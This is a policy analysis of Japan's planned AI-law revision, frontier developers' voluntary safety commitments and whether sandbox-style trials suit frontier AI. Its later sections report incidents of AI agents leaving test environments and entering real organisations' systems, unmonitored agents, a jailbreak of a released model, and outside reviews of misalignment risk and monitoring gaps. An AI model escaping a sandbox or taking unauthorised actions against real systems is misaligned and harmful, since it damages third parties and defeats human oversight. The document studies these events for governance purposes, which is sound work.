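The outline doesn't name the companies or the investigation. The companies may have been foreign developers, which was the concern raised in the interim report, or Japanese companies that thought the questions too broad. It is also unclear how many companies answered. Still, the finding matters a lot for agile governance, because a government that can't get information has little basis for revising its rules.

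Article 16 had other gaps. At the working group's first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others. One pointed out that the article covers cases where somebody's rights have already been infringed, and asked whether the government should be able to demand a report when harm was only likely. Another noted that industry-specific laws mostly apply close to the point of use, which leaves a model's development and testing without rules. These comments come from minutes described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026).

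### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, sets out a well-known theory of why polite requests might need penalties behind them. It describes enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators do most of their work at the base, where they persuade and advise companies. If a company refuses to co-operate, they move up to warnings, then fines or prosecution, and at the top they can take away its licence.

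Ayres and Braithwaite thought punishing everybody from the start would make companies that are willing to comply defensive, while persuasion alone would let unwilling ones take advantage. A severe penalty in reserve helps persuasion even if regulators seldom use it. Suppose answering a government survey costs a company ¥10 million in staff time. A company that cares only about money will refuse if there is no penalty, but if refusing could bring a ¥100 million fine, it should answer once it thinks the chance of being fined is above 10%.

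Administrative guidance fits this theory better than its gentle reputation suggests. A Japanese bank knows that the ministry advising it also controls things it needs, so ignoring the advice can bring a penalty of a kind. The AI Promotion Act let officials give advice, the base of the pyramid, but gave them none of the penalties above it. A developer that needed nothing else from the government could ignore the advice.

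The pyramid depends on repeated contact, though. Officials ask, wait, see what the company does and then raise the pressure. This suits a company that is slow to answer a survey much better than it suits a rare catastrophe, because the first serious failure may be the catastrophe itself, and officials may still be at the bottom of the pyramid when it happens.

### Four weeks of drafting

The working group has seven members, including law professors, lawyers, the head of an AI company and a representative of Japan's main business federation. The government set it up because of growing concern that highly capable AI could endanger lives, either through misuse or by behaving unexpectedly. At the first meeting, members disagreed about how far to go. Some asked the group to consider emergency orders and direct punishment for breaches, while others warned against treating every AI problem as a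 matter for AI law.

On 11 November the group's secretariat presented a draft that divided AI systems into those above and below some level of capability, and risks into specified risks and all others. The secretariat saw a strong need for binding AI law only for the specified risks from systems above that level. Existing laws and guidelines would handle the rest. The draft focused on companies that provide AI services, because other laws already punish people who use AI to commit crimes.

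The group circulated a fuller outline on 18 November, which limited the specified risks to large-scale disruption from cyberattacks, unexpected AI behaviour, and terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. The panel outlined the bill on 27 November. The table compares the current Act with the proposals.

| | Act of 2025 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety measures** | Non-binding guidelines | A legal duty for providers of highly capable AI |
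| **Information** | A duty to co-operate, with no penalty | Duties to report serious harm and answer official requests |
| **Official action** | Guidance and advice | Recommendations, then binding orders |
| **Penalties** | None | For breaking reporting duties or disobeying orders |
| **AI Safety Institute** | Evaluates the safety of models | A larger role |

IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, gives examples of the safety duty. A company would have to make its AI refuse questions about how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and stop it from breaking into other companies' servers unprompted. These rules are performance-based, and no developer can promise that a chatbot will refuse every dangerous question however it is worded, so the bill will need to define how much protection is enough.

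The duties would apply to foreign companies whose services reach a certain level of use in Japan. A business that builds another company's model into its own product would probably have lighter duties because, according to the outline, it is more reasonable for the original provider to take the safety measures. Nobody has yet decided how capable a system must be for the duties to apply. EU and Californian law use the computing power used to train a model, but a member of the working group expected capable models to need less of it over time and wanted tests of ability as well.

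Such tests could give the AI Safety Institute more work. The outline gives no details of the institute's larger role, but according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), it would carry out technical assessments of AI systems and judge whether their safeguards were adequate. Without an independent assessment, officials would have to rely largely on the developer's own account when deciding whether to issue an order.

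### Penalties for defiance

In its outline, the working group calls the penalties "indirect". It considers direct penalties for acts or omissions in developing or using AI inappropriate, and favours punishing companies that don't respond to the government. If a developer released a model without testing it properly and a criminal used the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the developer would have to report the harm. Officials could recommend better safeguards and, if the developer did nothing, order it to add them. The developer would face a penalty for hiding the incident or disobeying the order. If it reported promptly and obeyed, it would face no penalty under this law for the poor testing, although victims might have claims under other laws.

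This approach has advantages. The duty to be safe is vague and the technology changes quickly, so a company may not know beforehand exactly what the law requires. An order can specify what it must do, which leaves less room to argue about whether it complied. A company that won't be punished for a first mistake also has less reason to conceal it. A penalty for withholding information directly addresses the failure that the government has documented.

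The disadvantage is that the law gives a company little reason to spend money on safety before anybody complains. The company can wait for a recommendation, since complying then costs no more than acting earlier. That delay is tolerable for a minor fault, but if a model has already helped somebody release a pathogen, an order to improve its safeguards comes too late to help the victims.

METI's study group had proposed a tougher scheme, in which a company was criminally liable for an accident by default and had to co-operate to avoid prosecution. Under the new bill, companies still avoid punishment by co-operating, but the bill doesn't make them liable for the accident itself. The outline's list of proposed powers also omits the emergency orders and direct punishment that some members raised in October.

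The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also reports that officials could inspect companies' premises and publicly name companies that ignore them. But the 18 November outline set no maximum fine, and neither the Kyodo report relayed by IT之家 nor the Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) gives an amount. If Faisal's figure is right, the maximum fine is below California's $1 million and would do little to deter a large developer. METI's study group had suggested fines based on turnover for this reason. Losing its permits hurt the driverless taxi company Cruise far more than its fines did, but the reported powers over AI companies do not include suspending a service, although officials might be able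 to do this through an order.

### What the companies wanted

The working group heard from six companies on 11 November: Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from abroad, and NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan. The Cabinet Office kept OpenAI's and Sakana AI's presentations confidential, so outsiders can't check how closely the bill follows what those two asked for.

Anthropic told the group that voluntary efforts by AI companies were not enough. It supported clear rules and government supervision, limited to developers of the most advanced models, and suggested requiring them to report serious incidents and publish a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept each other's evaluations, so that developers would need only one test and one report. As with shared sandbox results in the EU, this would save work but could spread one authority's mistake.

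Google urged the government to avoid a rigid approach and any requirements on companies before they release a model. It wanted incident reports only for cases such as those that had caused serious damage in Japan. This would keep the paperwork manageable, but it would leave out near misses. The working group's outline seems to adopt part of Google's position. Companies would have to report serious harm once it had occurred, and the government could also demand information when serious harm was likely. But officials can't ask about a near miss unless they have reason to suspect one.

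SB Intuitions, an AI developer in the SoftBank group, wanted the government to request only the information it needed and to protect trade secrets. It also argued that the rules must apply equally to foreign services, because otherwise Japanese companies would bear costs that their foreign competitors avoided. All three companies have an interest in what they recommend, but SB Intuitions' point about foreign services is also right from the public's perspective. Most of the concern is about models from American companies, and a law that the government could enforce only against Japanese developers would not reach them.

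### Promotion continues

The outline states that Japan need not change its basic policy of promoting AI and becoming more competitive, and that regulating AI development or use as such would be inappropriate. In line with this policy, the government plans to review more than 16,000 laws and other rules to make it easier to use AI, according to *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026).

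Japan has already loosened its privacy rules and added penalties at the same time. In April 2026, the government proposed fining businesses that repeatedly commit serious violations and relaxing limits on the use of personal data to develop AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026). Parliament passed the revision in July, as Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports. The two changes are compatible, since a government can let companies do more with data while punishing the few that abuse it.

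Wang and Yokoyama were less confident that promotion and regulation would combine easily. Their review, which KeAi Publishing announced nine days before the working group first met, found that personal use of generative AI had risen sharply since the Act, although small companies still lagged behind large ones in using AI. But they warned that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare, high-impact events. If nearly every developer follows a guideline, the average risk may fall a lot, but a single careless developer can still cause a catastrophe.

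They also thought that writing promotion into law might make it harder to add regulation later. The November proposals provide some evidence for this, since the working group took care to limit penalties to defiance and to leave the promotion policy alone. But the group may have considered narrow penalties the better design. The government outlined the penalties within 18 months, so the Act's emphasis on promotion has not prevented regulation altogether.

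### Did soft law fail?

Critics of soft law could see the bill as an admission of failure. Japan asked companies to co-operate, some didn't, and the government now wants the power to compel them. The problem was also foreseeable. Three months before Parliament passed an Act without penalties, the interim report of February 2025 warned that foreign companies might be harder to deal with. Its list of AI risks and applicable laws also included no law for the risk of people losing control of highly advanced AI.

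Supporters of agile governance could reply that the system revised itself as designed. The government began with light rules and included a review clause. When it found companies that would not co-operate voluntarily, it proposed binding duties for a narrow group of them, as the interim report had recommended for such cases. It acted on growing concern, without waiting for a disaster in Japan. METI's original model of agile governance included penalties, so adding them brings the AI law closer to that model.

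Both accounts are partly right, but about different things. Voluntary disclosure failed with some companies, which was serious because the rest of the system depends on information. Voluntary guidelines have not failed for AI in general, and the working group would keep them for most systems and most risks. The review clause worked by giving the government a reason to return to the law early. It is less clear that Japan's own monitoring drove the change, since much of the pressure came from new models and the threat of cyberattacks, which the government could have read about in the news.

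The government intends to submit the bill to revise the law to parliament in the session that opens in early 2027, according to Faisal, and officials still have to settle which systems it covers and how to enforce it abroad. Until the bill takes effect, a developer can decline to answer a request under Article 16 without paying a fine.

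## Do frontier AI developers keep their voluntary safety commitments?

Frontier developers have made many public promises about safety since 2023, and their record of keeping them is mixed. The largest developers can show evidence for most of what they promised the White House, though they have published little about how they protect their models from theft. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. The companies that declined to help Japan's investigation broke no published promise by doing so.

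### The promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks, guard against theft and earn public trust, for example by labelling AI-generated images. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. But nobody created a way to monitor whether the companies kept them, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

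Also in 2023, the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI after talks that Japan started in Hiroshima. Unlike the White House commitments, the code has no company signatories, but companies can answer a questionnaire about how they follow it, and the OECD publishes the answers.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government, which hosted the summit with South Korea, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate".

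Some developers already had such frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar documents within months. In a framework, the developer names abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them and which safeguards it will add. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that the policies also set conditions for halting development, and that developers may update the policies as they learn more. This is agile governance almost entirely inside one company, which writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them and decides when to change them.

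### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company offers rewards to people who find flaws in its systems. They looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every case separately, and the full team settled any disagreements between them.

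The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%, followed by Amazon and Meta at 67%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied a lot between commitments.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report which uses are inappropriate | 15 |
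| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the types of risk listed | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

It is not surprising that every company described its models' abilities, since that is also good advertising.

Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Companies averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, but that can't be right if 11 companies scored zero and none got full marks.) Some of the 11 hardly develop models, so the commitment never suited them. Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws, averaging 34%.

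### Disclosure and safety

These scores measure what companies disclose, not how safe their models are. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised public reporting in just one of the eight commitments, and a developer with excellent security has good reason to withhold details that could help thieves.

A company can also score well without doing much. The average score for labelling AI-generated images and audio was 92%, but half the companies had nothing to label because they made no models that produced either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

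The vague wording of the promises made scoring harder. The two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases, and it is hard to see how a company could break a promise to "commit generally" to advancing privacy. The scores also don't show that the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already matched the commitments more closely.

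Public documents can also miss serious lapses. Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that its filters against biological-weapons misuse had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Before that disclosure, an outsider who scored Anthropic from its published safety policies could not have known about the lapse.

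### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In its original framework, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The framework did influence the company, which activated stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons for some of its models in May 2025. Anthropic also says that it has added safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure whether a model had passed a threshold.

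On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this framework with one that has no such promise to pause. The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. The company publishes safety goals and grades its own progress, but does not treat the goals as "hard commitments". It promised a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances.

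Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies were finished, more powerful models were available. It added that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report had described as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

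In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and saw little reason for any other company to make this commitment if Anthropic couldn't.

The difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities is a serious problem, and a pause triggered by an unreliable test might achieve little. The other reasons for dropping the promise are less convincing. Anthropic acknowledges that when it wrote the first version of the policy, it already expected some later safeguards to be too difficult for one company, and hoped governments would have stepped in by then. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing is expensive and competitors keep going. Anthropic did announce the change openly, before its models reached the highest levels in the old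 policy. That is much better than quietly ignoring the promise, but the change still gives outsiders less reason to rely on the next one.

The change also exposes a weakness in the Seoul commitments, because a company that can change its own thresholds never has to exceed them. Anthropic revised its policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. An updated threshold isn't necessarily looser, and a bad threshold shouldn't be kept just for consistency, but the company making the change would also have to pay for stricter safeguards.

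### More access for outside evaluators

Anthropic has tightened its arrangements for outside review. In February 2026 its policy did not require external review for its current models. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. On 15 October the company announced that it had begun giving this access to six people from METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete. They received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic can redact confidential information from their risk analysis but cannot veto its publication, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

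Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers behind them, while METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't order it to do anything.

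### METR's verdict on Anthropic's evidence

METR's published reviews have not been especially gentle, despite its social ties. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

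The models' limited ability provides only temporary protection. If models keep improving, Anthropic's case will have to depend more on its safeguards and training, in which the reviewers had less confidence. But this review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and was done under older terms that let the company veto publication, although Anthropic made no redactions.

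METR had reached a similar verdict in May on the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI automating research. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR still thought the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

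The November review involved much deeper access to Anthropic, but outsiders can check less of the reasoning behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a legitimate concern, since the details that would let outsiders judge the risk might also show rivals how to speed up their research. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was redacted.

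Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot assessment by METR in early 2026, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A separate METR review that October found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI then extended the monitoring, as it explained in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

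### The case for voluntary measures

Voluntary measures can start quickly. The first companies made their White House commitments almost two years before Japan passed its AI law. Companies can also try out a method before anybody makes it compulsory. In October 2025, for example, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practised writing a risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which METR and others at Anthropic reviewed. Four months later, Anthropic made regular risk reports part of its policy.

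Working with outsiders has helped Anthropic find at least one problem it had missed. The company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the records of a fourth only while assembling material for METR, an outside organisation. They then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

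California, New York and the EU also drew on the frameworks when they wrote rules for frontier developers. In this respect the voluntary system worked as supporters of agile governance hope, with companies developing a practice that governments then required.

But commercial pressure is strongest when a promise matters most, because a developer loses little by publishing a framework, though it may lose customers and investors by delaying a model. The developer can also choose which evidence to release. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that companies' current claims about keeping control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anybody to verify or disprove. Cotra (2026), *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of the underlying evidence. Other developers could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could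 form their own views, and everybody could more easily spot an evaluator who was too friendly to the company.

Voluntary disclosure can also put honest companies at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists other lapses that Anthropic's August risk report revealed besides the missing filters, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Such admissions help outsiders judge the risk, but they bring bad publicity, and a competitor with the same problems can look safer by saying nothing.

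## Which conditions for safe trials does frontier AI meet?

Under voluntary commitments, frontier developers largely supervise themselves, and a regulatory sandbox would add an outside supervisor. But a supervised trial is a sensible way to learn only if its failures stay small enough to correct. Frontier AI meets this condition in many everyday uses but mostly not for severe risks, because one failure could harm people far outside the trial and nobody could undo the worst of the damage.

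### Six conditions

The trials of financial products, scooters, drones and cars suggest six conditions that make learning by trial defensible:

- The regulator can limit exposure, meaning how many people and how much property a failure can reach.
- Harm becomes visible soon, while the trial is still small.
- Somebody can repair the harm or properly compensate the victims.
- An identifiable company or person can pay for the harm and stop the product.
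- The regulator can judge the evidence without having to take the company's word for it.
- There is time to act between the first warning and serious harm.

Together, these conditions describe products with what Collingridge called a low "control cost". The table gives a rough judgement of how well four products meet them. The last column covers the severe risks of a frontier model (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control), not everyday mistakes such as a wrong date in a summary.

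| Condition | Payment app | Delivery drone | Driverless taxi | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limited exposure** | Yes. The regulator can cap customers and sums | Yes. A few drones can fly over empty land | Mostly. Permits restrict areas, but other road users can't opt out | Partly. Limits on access fail if somebody steals the model or it acts outside its test |
| **Visible harm** | Mostly. Customers notice missing money, but bad advice takes longer to show | Yes. People notice a crash | Mostly. Crashes are obvious, delayed ambulances less so | Partly. Misuse can stay hidden for months |
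| **Repair** | Yes. The company can refund customers | Partly. Money can replace a roof but not a life | Partly, for the same reason | No, for the worst cases. Nobody can recall a pathogen |
| **Someone to pay or stop** | Yes. The company holds funds and can close the app | Yes. An insured operator can ground its drones | Yes. The operator can park its fleet | Partly. A developer can switch off its own service but not copies elsewhere, and could not pay for a catastrophe |
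| **Evidence the regulator can judge** | Yes. Payments leave records | Mostly. Inspectors can test the drone, but flight data are thin | Mostly. Regulators can compare crashes and mileage | Rarely. Developers hold most of the evidence, and dangerous abilities are hard to measure |
| **Time to act** | Yes | Yes | Mostly. One update can put a fault in every car | Doubtful. Abilities grow within months and an attack may take hours |

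Strength on one condition can make up for weakness on another. Drones and driverless taxis can cause deaths, which can't be repaired, but regulators have accepted some of that risk because a single drone or car can kill only a few people. A fault in a savings app might stay hidden for a year, but the company can still refund everybody. A frontier model is weak on both exposure and repair, so neither can compensate for the other.

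### What a limit on users achieves

The numbers in this example are invented. A company tries out a payment app with 1,000 customers, none of whom can keep more than £200 in it. If every customer loses everything, the total loss is £200,000, and it can't be higher. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance of losing the full £200. The expected loss, which is the average over many such trials, is:

expected loss = n × p × L

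Here n is the number of customers, p is each customer's chance of a loss and L is the size of that loss. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × £200, or £2,000. With only 100 customers, it would fall to £200 and the worst possible loss would fall to £20,000.

Now suppose the trial is of an AI system that could cause £10 billion of damage to people outside it, for instance by helping one user to shut down a power grid. The expected loss from such a disaster is roughly:

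expected loss = (b + n × s) × C

C is the £10 billion of damage, and s is the chance that any one user causes it, say one in a million. The term b is the chance that it happens for a reason unrelated to the number of users, such as a thief copying the model or an accident in the developer's own tests, say one in 2,000. Chances this small can be added with little error, so with 1,000 users the expected loss is about (0.0005 + 0.001) × £10 billion, or £15 million.

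If the regulator cuts the trial to 100 users, it removes 90% of the users but only 60% of the expected loss, which falls to £6 million. The worst loss is still £10 billion. In the payment trial, the average and worst losses are both proportional to the number of customers, so the regulator can make them as small as it likes by admitting fewer customers. The number of users in the AI trial affects only part of the probability of a loss and has no effect on the amount of damage.

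The developer can also reduce the expected loss from the AI system by choosing trustworthy users, which lowers s, or by improving its security, which lowers b. Other people can lower C by making power grids harder to attack. These measures can matter more than the number of users, and a regulator that copied the payment trial's cap would miss them.

### Failures before there are any customers

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A cap on customers would not have helped, because OpenAI was testing the agents itself.

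In the same summer that OpenAI's test went wrong, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real-world systems during security evaluations, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed its security and says that work remains. A regulator running a sandbox shouldn't assume that it can keep a model inside a test when a government laboratory that specialises in dangerous abilities can't always do so.

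These failures also show how hard it is to judge the evidence. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three outside investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. They published their findings on 26 August, almost seven weeks after the incident reportedly began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR now wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records of their actions, interview staff, and search training data for similar behaviour. Few regulators could use that access well without hiring specialists. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the incident a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. If that personal opinion is right, regulators can't count on a series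 of small failures to learn from.

A sandbox usually begins when a company wants to put a product on the market. A trial that starts then would miss the months in which a frontier developer may already have been testing a model and using it for its own research, often with access to valuable computers. Before releasing its Astra model, for example, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines that level to include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

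### Published weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anybody can download and run the model. Researchers can then study it, and a hospital can use it without sending patients' records to another company. But the developer can't take the model back, because every download is a complete copy on a computer the developer doesn't control, and its owner can make more copies. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can delete the original file and publish a safer version, but people who have the old version can keep using it.

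Users can also retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. AISI assessed this approach on openly available protein models and found it effective, but not necessarily durable once someone trains the model further.

Once a model's weights are published, a regulator can no longer end a trial by shutting the product down. Japan's transport ministry had a similar problem when it could not reach every owner of a faulty e-scooter, but its problem was milder because scooters, unlike weights, cannot be copied for free.

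Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed models are useful. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this doesn't predict whether open models will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability. If the gap stays about the same, keeping a dangerous model off the market gives everyone else a few months to prepare.

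### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Supporters of trials can reply that frontier AI already has something like a sandbox. In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few selected users and adds more as evidence of safety accumulates. Governments also test some models. This is the best argument for treating frontier AI like other new products, and the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrates it best.

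In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the software industry needed time to prepare (Willison, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). It gave the model to about 50 partners so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the restricted release as "public-spirited".

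The praise seems deserved. Choosing partners who had systems to defend made misuse less likely than admitting the same number of strangers would have. Later attackers could not use the flaws that the partners fixed, so the trial also reduced the damage a future model could do. An ordinary sandbox rarely reduces risk for people outside it. Martin reported in September that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is consistent with the restricted release having prevented attacks, but doesn't prove that it did.

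However, the limit on access failed on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, when a handful of people in a private online forum got into Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). A few uninvited customers would hardly matter in a trial of a payment app, but they might be dangerous if they can use a model that finds serious flaws in every major operating system.

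Anthropic and its partners learned a lot from the restricted release about software flaws and how to fix them. They could learn much less about how the model would behave in public, because the partners were chosen for their good intentions. Anthropic still separates the two groups. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, while the public gets Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

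### Who could have refused?

Anthropic designed the trial, chose the participants and decided when to widen it. The White House objected to an earlier plan to add about 70 companies, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic later expanded the programme after several weeks of work with the government and others, so the objection may have had some influence. But Anthropic did not submit an application that an official could have rejected, and there was no agreed point at which the trial had to stop.

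The US government did stop a release two months later, using a power not designed for that purpose. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Three days later the government imposed export controls barring foreign nationals from using it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it switched off the model for everyone. It also switched off Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known American use of export controls in this way.

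The shutdown shows that a developer can quickly withdraw a model that runs on its own computers. It gives less reassurance that the government can judge the evidence well. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no specific details of the danger. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws when Anthropic later tested them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known things it did not share. But outsiders could not tell whether officials had prevented a serious risk or withdrawn a popular product for 18 days over a minor one.

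Part of the difficulty is that nobody had agreed how to measure the severity of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale. It would consider how much ability a jailbreak gives the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how much work an attack still takes, and how easily others could discover the jailbreak. The scale would also help officials, although they may not want the companies they oversee to decide alone what counts as severe.

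The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government's role in checking models before release was still unsettled, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In a sandbox, by contrast, the company knows the conditions before the trial starts.

### Britain's cyber tests

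Government testing can provide evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's own claims. AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated company networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of these networks, which was small and weakly defended. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. It published the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

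The simulated network limited the damage, since no real business depended on it. The result was also clear, because 12 successes in 12 runs are strong evidence that a model can do something. By contrast, 12 runs without an accident would still be compatible with an accident rate of one in five. Tests of ability therefore avoid much of the 3/n problem that makes rare failures hard to measure.

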